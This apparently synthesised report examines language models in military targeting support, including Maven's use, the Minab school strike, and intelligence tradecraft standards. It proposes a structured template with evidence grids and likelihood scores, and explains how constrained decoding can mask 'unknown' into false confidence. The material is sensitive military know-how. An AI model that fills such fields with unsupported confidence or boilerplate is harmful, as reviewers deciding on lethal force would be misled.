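# Structured Recommendations from Language Models in Military Targeting: Prose Rationale, Evidence Tables and Calibrated Scores

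## The problem and the proposed format

Targeting decision support is software that helps military staff find possible targets and judge what they are. It combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and maps, and marks objects of interest for a person to accept or reject. Much of the work is assessing what a building contains and who goes in and out of it, before anyone decides whether to use force.

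The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project launched in 2017. The software company Palantir is its main integrator. ExecutiveGov, in *Cameron Stanley* (2026), describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

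### Where language models came in

Maven began with computer vision, which picks out objects in camera footage, as Jon Bateman recalled in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment. Language models came later. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes tools that gather and display battlefield data from tools that suggest courses of action to a commander. Computer vision mostly serves the first purpose, but a language model can also shape the commander's decision, because it can argue for an option as well as find the material.

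Drinkall counted Maven among the tools that suggest options, but could only infer from the contracts that it used language models. The BBC provided better evidence in October 2026, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the system told the BBC that data from Maven went into Anthropic's model, Claude, and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. One source, who had seen a demonstration by Palantir, said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs, which went up the chain of command. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that, according to Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's models and now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google,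 along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

The one-page brief matters more here than the choice of model. An officer two levels up may never open the image or the original report, so the brief may be the only evidence that officer sees.

### Five thousand targets a day

Most later accounts repeat numbers from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises her figures. She counts more than 179 data feeds running into the system, and reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them.

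The lower number has some support elsewhere. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before. An excerpt from Manson's book, relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, describes a similar increase, from under a hundred targets a day at first to a thousand with computer vision. The two accounts are not wholly independent, because CSIS lists Manson's book among its materials.

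The higher figure, 5,000 targets a day, has weaker support. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, it comes from one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Outlets that repeat the figure add no further evidence, and they disagree about what the official was counting. GZERO Media writes of targets "processed", while the review describes targets identified and hit. Public strike totals are far lower. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 targets struck by the one-month mark, or roughly 430 a day. The 5,000 figure is therefore best read as a claim about capacity, since no public evidence shows that a staff ever worked through that many targets in a day.

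Even the lower figure leaves little time for checking. Sankar told CBS that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Taken literally, this means each strike once took about four hours of one person's work to plan and now takes about 14 seconds. Sankar sells the system, and planning a strike is a different task from verifying what the target is, but these figures give an idea of the pace that a careful reader has to resist.

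Manson's most telling example is an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but came to accept it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on the screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, so it cannot show how common the habit is. But it makes the official assurance that commanders always make the final decision less comforting, because a person can make that decision and still add nothing to it.

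### What a reviewer needs

In this report, the *reviewer* is the person who reads a recommendation and accepts, rejects or questions it. Human control over targeting depends on whether the reviewer could realistically have rejected a recommendation, and on what grounds.

A strike on the first day of the Iran war illustrates the problem. Two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 123 children by Bloomberg's count. The site had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, and an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, where the site was still listed as a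 military facility. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Palantir disputes this. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, the company told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and Sankar called the account of overreliance inaccurate and said human error was likely. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, and nothing reported so far establishes that software chose the school. But the process has the same gap in both versions, because the staff expected the system to catch stale information and Palantir did not consider that the system's job.

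A reviewer at Minab would have needed to know how old the site's military classification was, what it was based on, and whether any evidence contradicted it. The reviewer would also have needed a plain statement that nobody had recently checked for civilians. A fluent paragraph can read well and still leave out all of this. Reviewers also need time and the standing to refuse, which no document format can supply. Nor could a template have retrieved the analyst's note from a database it could not access. But it could have put a date beside the classification, which might have made a reader hesitate.

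### Actionable, plausible and poorly grounded

In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) at Howard University tried to measure whether this is a real weakness of language models or only of one hurried staff. They collected 240 pairs of prompts and model responses. The scenarios included maritime and near-military decisions: whether an approaching object is a ship under standard procedures, whether to engage or withdraw on meeting a friendly vessel, and whether to fight a hostile one or retreat. Reviewers scored each response from 1 to 5 on six qualities, judging how a human decision-maker would probably take it. They did not check whether the response was correct.

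The responses scored well on plausibility and actionability (how well a response supports concrete action). Both means fell between 3.43 and 4.21, the range reported for four of the six qualities together. Grounding transparency (how clearly a response indicates its sources, assumptions or basis) averaged about 2.4, and the score for communicating uncertainty was 2.22.

More polished responses tended to be better grounded, but the rank correlation between grounding and a combined score for surface quality was only 0.54, too weak for a reader to infer one from the other. About 35 responses, or 14.6% of the items, combined high surface quality with low grounding. These are the dangerous ones, because a reader can't tell from their presentation that they are poorly grounded.

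The study's main weakness is low agreement between the raters. Nias and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.23 for actionability, 0.22 for plausibility, 0.13 for grounding transparency and 0.04 for uncertainty. They attribute this partly to a small pool of raters with uneven overlap and partly to real ambiguity in the responses. They may be right, but with agreement this low, the 2.4 is a rough estimate and the 14.6% is rougher still. They also don't name the models that produced the responses, and their raters judged the texts for a study, with no operation under way. The direction of the gap still holds, and the gap is wide on a five-point scale. The low agreement also suggests that reviewers may not easily spot weak grounding, since raters who were asked to look for it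 could not agree on where it was.

### The parts of the template

The proposed remedy is to replace the model's free-text recommendations with *structured hybrid outputs*. A structured hybrid output is a recommendation in a fixed template that combines a short piece of prose with a table of evidence, scores and stated gaps.

The format starts with the judgement, a single claim that could turn out true or false. Next is the *rationale*, a few sentences that explain why the model reached the judgement. The *evidence grid* follows, a table with one row per source. Each row records what the source contains, how good it is, and whether it supports or contradicts the judgement. A source that contradicts the judgement gets a row like any other, and this equal treatment is harder to achieve in a paragraph written to persuade.

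The format then gives two ratings that people often confuse in ordinary speech. *Likelihood* is the stated probability that the judgement is true. *Confidence* describes how well the quality, quantity and independence of the evidence support that probability. A coin that a laboratory has tested for a year and a coin from a stranger's pocket may both get a likelihood of 50% for heads, but the tested coin gets higher confidence. Likelihoods can be checked against events, at least over many cases. If they have good *calibration*, about three quarters of the judgements given 75% prove true.

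The last field lists the *gaps*, or information relevant to the judgement that is missing, out of date or unverified. A *schema* defines the template's fields and their allowed values in machine-readable form, so that a program can reject an output that omits a field.

### Building A, twice

Take an invented case. A staff wants to know what a certain Building A is for, and it has three sources: an overhead image four days old, a report from one human source, and an online post. Asked for an assessment in ordinary prose, a model might produce this:

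> Building A is very likely an active ammunition store. Recent overhead imagery shows covered trucks at the loading doors, which is consistent with munitions being moved. Human reporting corroborates this and describes ammunition crates inside the building. Online reporting also supports the assessment. Together, these lines of evidence provide a solid basis for it.

Here is the same material in the template.

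Judgement: Building A is used as an ammunition store.

Rationale: One person reports seeing ammunition crates inside. The image shows trucks at the loading doors, which would fit either an ammunition store or an ordinary warehouse.

| Source | What it contains | Quality | Bearing on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead image, four days old | Covered trucks at the loading doors | Clear picture, no view of the contents | Supports weakly |
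| Human-source report | One person describes ammunition crates inside | Reliability unknown, no second witness | Supports |
| Online post | Calls the building an ammunition store | Origin unverified, may repeat the human source | Supports weakly |

Likelihood: 75%

Confidence: low. Most of the weight rests on one untested witness, and the sources may not be independent.

Gaps: no recent view of civilian use; unverified origin of the online post.

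Most of the paragraph's phrases are defensible individually, but together they make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Four days is fairly recent, and trucks at a loading door are consistent with the movement of munitions, though equally with the movement of civilian goods such as flour. "Corroborates" implies that the human source and the image bear on the same fact, but only the human source claims to have seen what is inside. "Online reporting" makes one post of unknown origin sound like journalism, and "several lines of evidence" counts that post as a separate line, though it may repeat the same witness's account. The paragraph also doesn't mention civilians, and someone reading quickly has no reason to notice the omission.

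The template puts each weakness in a predictable place. It also usefully separates the 75% probability from the low confidence. On this evidence the claim is more likely true than false, but a single new fact, such as a photograph of families at the door, could change the assessment completely. How well three such sources justify 75% depends on how much each should move the estimate and on whether they are independent.

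A careful analyst could put all of these caveats into prose, so comparing the template with a glib paragraph flatters the template. The better argument for fixed fields is that they make omissions easier to notice. Readers may not notice that a paragraph leaves out civilian use, but they can see an empty box under "gaps". This argument is shaky for language models, because a model told to fill a box will fill it. It can write "low" because cautious documents tend to contain the word, produce 75% with no method behind it, and list two harmless gaps while missing the one that matters. A grid full of such entries could be worse than the paragraph, because it would give the false impression that someone had checked the assessment.

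The format's value still depends on whether the fields can be made informative, so that different evidence would reliably produce different entries, and on whether reviewers use them. The artillery targeter about to click "accept" might have noticed the grid and the gaps and stopped, or he might have read two sentences of rationale, found them sensible, and clicked. Experiments on *reliance*, the extent to which a person's decision follows a model's advice, help show which is more likely. The most relevant are those on *overreliance*, which is following the advice when it is wrong. Most reliance experiments took place outside military settings.

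## What military and intelligence reporting formats offer

Armed forces and intelligence agencies used fixed reporting formats long before language models, because people under pressure leave things out. Most of the fields in a structured hybrid output have a precedent in one of these formats. Researchers have tested how consistently people apply the best-known American standards for intelligence analysis, and their results suggest that a template alone does not ensure that people follow it.

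### Observation reports and formatted messages

The simplest precedent is SALUTE, a format for reporting what an enemy force is doing. The letters stand for size, activity, location, unit identification, time and equipment, according to the caption of a 2017 training photograph from the 913th Airlift Group of the US Air Force Reserve. The format is easy enough for people outside intelligence work to use. In the photograph, a medic uses a surveillance photo to make a SALUTE report to a public affairs officer.

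Soldiers often use SALUTE for a spot report, which carries information that must be sent quickly. According to Army Study Guide, an unofficial site that reproduces Army training tasks, a spot report has no required format, but SALUTE's six headings make sure the essential information is reported.

Army training teaches observers to fill in the headings with what they see. They report ten infantrymen rather than an infantry squad, and three tanks rather than a tank platoon, because "squad" and "platoon" are conclusions about how the enemy is organised. A soldier who can't identify the unit describes uniforms, patches, headgear or vehicle markings under that heading instead of guessing. A model that can't tell what a building is for could likewise list what is visible.

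However, SALUTE has no heading for judgements or doubt. It records one observation by one observer, so it is a good model for a single row of the evidence grid but not for the whole template.

Formatted message standards apply the same idea in a form that software can read. The US Message Text Format and its NATO counterpart, ADatP-3, divide a message into named sets, each covering one subject, and divide most sets into fields in a fixed order. Many fields accept only certain entries, such as a code from a list, a date or a grid reference. A receiving system can therefore sort the messages, plot positions on a map and reject a message with a malformed date. Both standards also provide free-text sets for remarks that the codes do not cover. The U.S. Army (2007) published its own numbered catalogue of reports and messages, which lists the spot report as S060, and updated that entry in 2009.

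Software can check that a date field in these messages contains a valid date but not that the date is correct, and the same limit applies to any schema, including one for a language model's output. The messages also let a sender attach a free-text remark to the coded line it amplifies, so the reader knows which fact the remark is about. In a structured hybrid output, the rationale stands alone near the top, and the reader has to work out which row of the grid supports each sentence. Naming the row in each sentence would be a simple fix.

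A staff paper that argues for a judgement follows another convention, which officers call "bottom line up front", in which the writer states the conclusion first and then supports it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, includes this convention among the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for the US intelligence agencies it oversees.

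The template follows the convention of opening with the judgement. This suits a busy reader, but someone who reads only the first line will miss the reservations. They would read "Building A is used as an ammunition store" without learning that the likelihood is 75% and the confidence low. Printing both ratings beside the judgement, rather than below the grid, would reduce that risk.

### The nine tradecraft standards

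Directive 203 grew out of two failures. US agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they produced a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress called for common standards of analysis in a 2004 law, and ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007. The 2015 version requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft standards", which cover how analysts reason and present their results.

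ODNI wrote these standards for people. The table shows what each one would require if a language model had produced the assessment of Building A, and where the template has room for it.

| Tradecraft standard | What the model's output would need | Place in the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | The age, access and possible bias of each source, any risk of deception, and how the model found and used the material | Evidence grid, except for methods |
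| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | A probability, the soundness of its basis, the causes of doubt and the facts that would change it | Likelihood, confidence and gaps |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements | "Covered trucks at the loading doors" in one place, "munitions being moved" in another | Grid and rationale, but no field for assumptions |
| 4. Analyse alternatives | A rival explanation, such as an ordinary warehouse, with its strengths and weaknesses | None |
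| 5. Show relevance and address implications | An answer to the question the staff asked, and what it means for them | Rationale, in part |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The main message first, then the support for it and any significant contrary information | Judgement, rationale and grid |
| 7. Explain change or consistency | Whether the judgement is new, revised or carried over, and why | None |
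| 8. Make accurate judgements | A claim precise enough to check later | Judgement |
| 9. Use visual information where it helps | A map or marked image where position matters | Grid, in part |

The missing field for alternatives is the more serious omission. The rationale for Building A includes the caveat that the trucks would also fit an ordinary warehouse, but the template does not require the model to name the warehouse as an alternative explanation, estimate its probability or explain why it seems less convincing. ODNI considers alternatives particularly important when a judgement is very uncertain or when an unlikely outcome would have a high impact. A civilian building mistaken by staff for an ammunition store meets both conditions, so a targeting template should have a field for alternatives.

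Standard 7 matters for outdated information, such as the database entry for the school at Minab. A field showing whether each classification was new, revised or carried over might have drawn attention to that entry. ODNI also tells analysts to avoid boilerplate in this part of a product. That warning is useful because a model could easily write "consistent with previous reporting" beside every old target.

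The directive exempts recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports, from having to confirm that a judgement is unchanged. A target list that software refreshes every day looks much like a recurrent product, but applying the exemption to it would be dangerous because its unchanged entries are the ones most likely to be out of date.

Under Standards 2, 3 and 4, analysts should identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter the assessment. For Building A, one indicator would be a photograph of families at the door. The template lists what information is missing but not what the reader should conclude if it is found, which could be added in a few more words per gap.

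Standard 8 concerns accuracy, which no field can display, but it can still require a claim that someone could later prove right or wrong. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, which argues that Army intelligence should adopt the nine standards, notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency applies stricter rules. Its analysts must write "likely" rather than "more likely", and must assess events, actions or behaviour instead of beliefs. Under these rules, an analyst could assess what a building is used for but not what its owners have in mind.

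### Describing the sources

Standard 1 relies on a companion directive for the details of sourcing. That directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206), divides sourcing into three main parts.

A *source reference citation* is a numbered endnote that identifies who produced the source, when it appeared and how to retrieve it. It should point to the most original source available. A *source descriptor* briefly describes what makes a source more or less credible, such as its access, motives and possible bias, the age of its information, or the chance of deception. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document, and they must indicate and explain any substantial change. Under the same rule, a language model could not change "reliability unknown" to "a well-placed source"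 without a visible note.

A *source summary statement* assesses the sources as a set. It should cover their collective strengths and weaknesses, identify the sources that matter most to the key judgements, and state which sources meaningfully corroborate or conflict with one another. For Building A, it might read as follows.

> The judgement rests mainly on one human source of unknown reliability. The image is clear but does not show what the building contains. The online post may repeat the human source, so it does not count as corroboration.

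These three sentences explain how the sources relate to one another, which an evidence grid does badly. A grid rates its sources row by row, so two rows that "support" a judgement look like two pieces of evidence even when one is a copy of the other. The template partly makes up for this in the line that explains the low confidence rating, but a separate summary statement would be harder to overlook. ODNI strongly encourages such statements but does not require them, and considers them more important as sources become more numerous or complex.

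Directive 206 also lets an agency release a product without full sourcing when a crisis or time-sensitive military operation makes full sourcing infeasible, but the agency must reissue the product with full sourcing within 30 days. That delay may be tolerable for a political assessment, but in targeting the sourcing could arrive weeks after the strike. The delay is also less justified when software assembles the assessment, because the system can immediately list the documents it has retrieved. A targeting template could therefore require the basic facts about each source before release, even in urgent cases.

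Neither directive automatically covers a recommendation on a targeting screen. Directive 206 applies to product types that each agency has designated, and only when they go to readers outside the agency. Even where Directive 203 applies, agencies may not fully follow it. An NDU Press article (2023) claimed that the Defense Department's intelligence organisations, as a whole, had not met the directive's core principles.

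### How consistently people apply the standards

Nobody outside government had tested the nine standards before 2017, as far as the first researchers to try could establish. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identified three assumptions behind the claim that Directive 203 improves analysis: that people apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. Their two experiments addressed the first two assumptions and left the third for later work.

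The researchers used a slightly simplified version of the scale that ODNI's own evaluators use to grade reports. Raters judged each report as poor, fair, good or excellent on most of eight standards. The researchers dropped standard 7, on change and consistency, because the reports had no earlier versions to compare. The reports addressed invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them.

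In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London rated 27 reports, with three raters for each report. They had about half an hour to study the scale and no further guidance. In the second experiment, 36 new students rated 13 of the same reports. They first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on how to grade a practice report.

Marcoci and colleagues turned the ratings into an overall score in two ways. The "equal weights" method added them up. The "weighted" method gave more importance to evidence and reasoning, and set a minimum rating on every standard for each overall grade. They measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give a report similar scores and close to 0 when their disagreements are much larger than the differences between reports.

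| | No training | After group training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three raters, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among three raters, weighted | 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with the research team's ratings, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the research team's ratings, weighted | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Marcoci and colleagues call their findings cautiously optimistic, and training does seem to have helped, but the numbers are uncertain. Only ten reports in the second experiment had three raters, because some students failed to turn up. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.61 for agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.89, which includes zero, or no agreement.

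The design also made an improvement in agreement more likely. The researchers picked the 13 reports with the worst agreement the first time, and results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again, with or without training. The people who rated a given report had also just trained in the same small group, so some of their agreement may reflect habits they picked up from each other rather than a shared understanding of the standards.

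The closer match with the research team's ratings is some evidence against that reading, since the students had not seen those ratings. But the team had also written the reports, so its ratings are an imperfect measure of good reasoning.

The most useful result for a template is how agreement varied across the individual standards. After training, raters agreed more closely on how well a report expressed uncertainty and handled alternatives. Even with an explicit scale, they still disagreed substantially about the accuracy of its judgements, the clarity of its logic and how well it described its sources, which the evidence grid is meant to do.

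Marcoci and colleagues found that when one person uses the scale alone, the benefit of training is negligible and reliability is quite low. They concluded that no analyst should make such an assessment alone. ODNI's own procedure uses two evaluators and a third who checks their work, an arrangement the artillery targeter using Maven did not have.

### Form without substance

Raters could agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. This is a central worry for van Gelder, who worked on the same research project as Marcoci and his colleagues and has criticised ODNI's rating scale in detail. He reports that raters in a later study by the project complained of box-ticking. Standard 3, for example, asks whether a report separates information from assumptions. To judge this properly, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, but a tired rater may give points just because the report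 appears to separate the two.

A language model that fills every box it is given would do well with such a rater.

Van Gelder has other objections. Some standards combine separate matters, such as standard 1, which allows only one rating for sources and methods even though a report can describe its sources meticulously and leave out its methods. Other standards overlap, such as analysis of alternatives and sound argument. A report with "howling errors of logic" can still get a high total score. To check the alternatives properly, a rater has to think them through independently, which can take as much effort as writing the report.

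Van Gelder credits Mark Burgman, one of the three experimenters, with the idea of setting a minimum for each standard, so that good charts could never make up for bad logic, as they can when scores are simply added. The weighted method in the 2018 study worked roughly this way. Among three raters, it produced less agreement than simple addition both before and after training, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Such a rule may still be right in principle, but it does not help people agree on the ratings it uses.

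To reduce the workload, van Gelder suggests starting from full marks and deducting for specific faults. This would suit a hurried reviewer better than nine broad questions. Someone looking at Building A could quickly get definite answers to three questions: whether two rows share an origin, whether any source is older than the situation it describes, and whether the rationale contains a claim that no row supports.

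Critics of Directive 203 also doubt that bad analysis caused the failures that led to the directive. Marcoci and colleagues recount the case of Curve Ball, an informant whose claims about mobile biological weapons were central to the case against Iraq. The only US intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA about his credibility. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, and that those in power probably weren't very interested in whether he knew what he was talking about. A field for source quality would have been filled in correctly but probably would not have changed the outcome.

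National Intelligence University (2024) describes a rough consensus between the directive's champions and many of its critics that the standards are better than what came before, and are necessary but not sufficient for good analysis. The standards improve the weakest analysis more than the best. It is reasonable to expect the same of a template, and improving the weakest of the hurried one-page briefs would be worthwhile. However, none of this evidence shows that either the standards or a template makes judgements more accurate.

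### Carrying the standards over to language models

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, the American intelligence analyst McMahon (2024) tried to work out what a language model would have to do to meet these standards, concentrating on standards 3 and 4. The tool should cite its source documents, so that an analyst can retrace the finding, and quote them exactly when it claims to report their contents. It should update its assumptions when new information arrives, and when it offers an alternative explanation, it should explain why that explanation is weaker.

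McMahon's most useful requirement is that observations come before interpretation. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then stopped at the roadside. A summary that says he drove "evasively" replaces three observations with an interpretation. The tool should give the observations first. It may then suggest that he was trying to shake off surveillance, if it cites a source for what such attempts look like. This applies the rule about infantrymen and squads to text. The model broke that rule in the prose version of Building A when it wrote "consistent with munitions being moved".

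McMahon did not test whether models could do any of this. He also proposed adding a passage to Directive 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He wanted a person to own each assessment and be able to defend it without pointing to the tool.

Official sourcing rules have moved partly in this direction. ODNI has revised ICS 206-01, its standard for citing open sources, and an official said more updates would follow, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. The 2024 version covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research, a small research site.

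In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing invites research on whether a model's summaries can meet Directive 203's demands for objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. The staff notes that the same input can produce different outputs, that a model may invent its sources, and that a human analyst who behaved this way would not be trusted. The document is undated and reports no results.

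One answer is to leave the judgement entirely to human analysts. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* recommends that analysts record their judgements as structured data instead of compressing them into a finished narrative. The record would include each source's reliability and the credibility and weight of its information. It would also show where each piece of information came from and who had handled it. Nobody could revise a judgement afterwards, so analysts could be scored against what happened.

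The practitioners leave these judgements to people because a model's account of its own reasoning does not reliably show why it reached its conclusion. This also applies to the rationale in a structured hybrid output, which can be a good argument for the judgement without describing the process that produced it. A reviewer should therefore test the rationale against the evidence grid rather than accept it as a record of the model's reasoning. The practitioners build such systems themselves and concede that the systems do not yet have a long track record. Their examples are mostly commercial, and none concerns targeting.

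The closest thing to a field trial is an assistant that Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built for Brazilian Air Force image analysts, who identify radars, antennas and command posts. It runs without an internet connection and uses the relevant military manual to answer questions. The software divides documents into short overlapping passages, retrieves the 20 that best match a question, ranks them again with a more precise method and gives the language model at most five. Each passage keeps its document title and page number, so analysts can look up the source of an answer.

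Four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the manual. Three answered every question correctly and the fourth got eight right; they took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant got eight right in 7.1 minutes. Its score equaled the lowest of the four analysts' scores, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score.

The 7.1 minutes also come from a mode in which the model answered with only a letter. When it had to add a justification of two to four lines, which the researchers consider essential for auditing, the test took 20.3 minutes on a laptop, nearly three times as long, and the score stayed at eight. Of the two other models they tried, one kept its score when it had to justify its answers and the other fell from seven to five. That drop is weak evidence, because it is only two questions and the researchers changed another setting between the two modes.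 The written justifications improved no model's score, but they let someone check the answers. The models were small ones from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores and speed are a poor guide to what larger current systems can do.

The researchers also asked the analysts to write a reconnaissance report on a target by hand, and the analysts rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7 on average. Dantas and colleagues have not yet measured whether the assistant makes the task easier or the report better, but they plan to do so next.

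The format itself takes little effort to produce. During testing of the software, a reviewer who disliked an unstructured description of a target left a comment asking for numbered lists. The software added the comment to its instructions, and within two exchanges the model was producing numbered lists from the same evidence.

None of these proposals includes a finished template for a model's targeting recommendation. The Brazilian team comes closest, with a plan to fill standard target description sheets automatically from an analyst's conversation with the assistant. A sheet compiled that way would cover only what the analyst asked about. If the analyst didn't ask about civilians, the software would have to leave that field visibly blank.

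## How a model is made to fill the template

A model can leave a field blank only if the schema allows it. Designers decide this when they write the schema, before the model has seen any evidence, and their choices limit what a reviewer can learn from the output. Software then enforces the schema through *constrained decoding*, which lets the model choose only tokens that keep its output valid.

### From schema to permitted tokens

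A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Nothing in this process stops the model from leaving a bracket open or writing a paragraph where a number belongs.

The schema supplies the rules. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, wrote theirs in Pydantic, a Python library for defining data formats. In that notation, three of the template's fields might look like this:

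```
likelihood: int = Field(ge=0, le=100)
confidence: Literal["low", "moderate", "high"]
gaps: list[str] = Field(min_length=1)
```

The first line requires a whole number from 0 to 100, the second one of three words, and the third a list with at least one entry. The model's output is usually JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange labelled data.

Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into a structure it can check at every step. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two common tools for this. Outlines turns the schema into a regular expression, a pattern that text must match, and then into a finite state machine, which defines the permitted moves from each position in the form. XGrammar compiles a grammar and produces a bitmask, a row of ones and zeros with one digit per token. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4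 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and 19.5 seconds on the most complex schema. A staff that uses one template all day could store the compiled version.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe the generation loop in *JSONSchemaBench*. The software updates its position in the form and works out which tokens are valid there. It takes the model's probabilities, sets those of invalid tokens to zero, picks a token from the rest, adds it to the output and repeats the process. If the model has just opened the confidence field, the software can pick only tokens that begin "low", "moderate" or "high".

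The surviving probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software rescales them:

p′(t) = p(t)m(t) / Σ p(u)m(u)

Here p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and the mask m(t) is 1 if t is valid and 0 if it is not. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and p′(t) is the probability the software uses.

### How a mask erases "unknown"

Suppose the model has read the three sources on Building A and reached the confidence field. For simplicity, treat each possible entry as one token.

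| Entry | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| moderate | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| low | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |
| high | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |

The schema does not list "unknown", so the mask removes it. The other three probabilities add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 doubles it. The model's most probable entry was "unknown", meaning that the evidence could not be rated, but the output will most likely read "Confidence: moderate". A reviewer cannot tell this "moderate" from one that was the most probable entry before the mask was applied.

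Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower the chance of a correct answer, provided the schema permits that answer. If P is the model's unconstrained probability of writing the correct answer, and Z is the share of probability that survives the mask, multiplied over all the steps leading to that answer, then constrained decoding changes the probability from P to P/Z. This is never less than P, because Z is never more than 1. For Building A, masking doubles the probability of "low" from 0.15 to 0.30, which helps if "low" is the right entry. But if the right entry is "unknown", which the schema doesn't permit, masking cuts its probability from 0.50 to zero.

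The obvious fix is to add "unknown" to the permitted values. The software could also log how much probability the mask removed from each field and flag any field where it removed a lot. This measure would be noisy, because some of the removed probability may belong to harmless variants such as "Moderate" with a capital letter, but it would take almost no extra work to record.

Masking can also distort entries that span several tokens, because the software checks only whether the next token is valid. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts strings of five binary digits but requires any string that begins with 0 to continue with only zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. A model that gives every five-digit binary string equal probability should, when limited to valid strings, produce 00000 one time in 17. Under masking,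 it picks 0 as the first digit half the time and must then pick 0 for the rest, so it produces 00000 half the time.

Something similar could happen in a field for a building's purpose. Without the mask, a model might write "military or civilian, unclear". If "military store" is the only permitted entry that starts with "military", the mask forces the model to complete that entry once it has written the first word, so the field gives a firm answer where the model would have expressed uncertainty.

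### What a valid form leaves open

As with the date fields in military messages, software can check the form of each entry for Building A but not its truth.

| Field | What the schema can require | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | One statement, or one value from a list | What the building is used for |
| Evidence grid | A minimum number of rows and a permitted rating in each | Whether a row reports its source accurately |
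| Likelihood | A whole number from 0 to 100 | Whether 75% is a reasonable estimate |
| Confidence | One of the listed words | Whether "low" fits the evidence |
| Gaps | At least one entry | Whether the list includes the gap that matters |

Even the guarantee that an output will have the right form depends on the software. Geng and colleagues tried six constrained-decoding tools on about 10,000 real schemas and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst. They also ran four of the tools through an official test suite covering 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 of those categories, while a tool called Guidance did so in only one. Some tools also blocked valid outputs. The software has changed since then, but in the April 2026 update of *Structured output from LLMs*, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks still warns that the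 major providers support different parts of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing these schemas. A staff should therefore run a separate validator on every finished output, even when the provider promises compliance.

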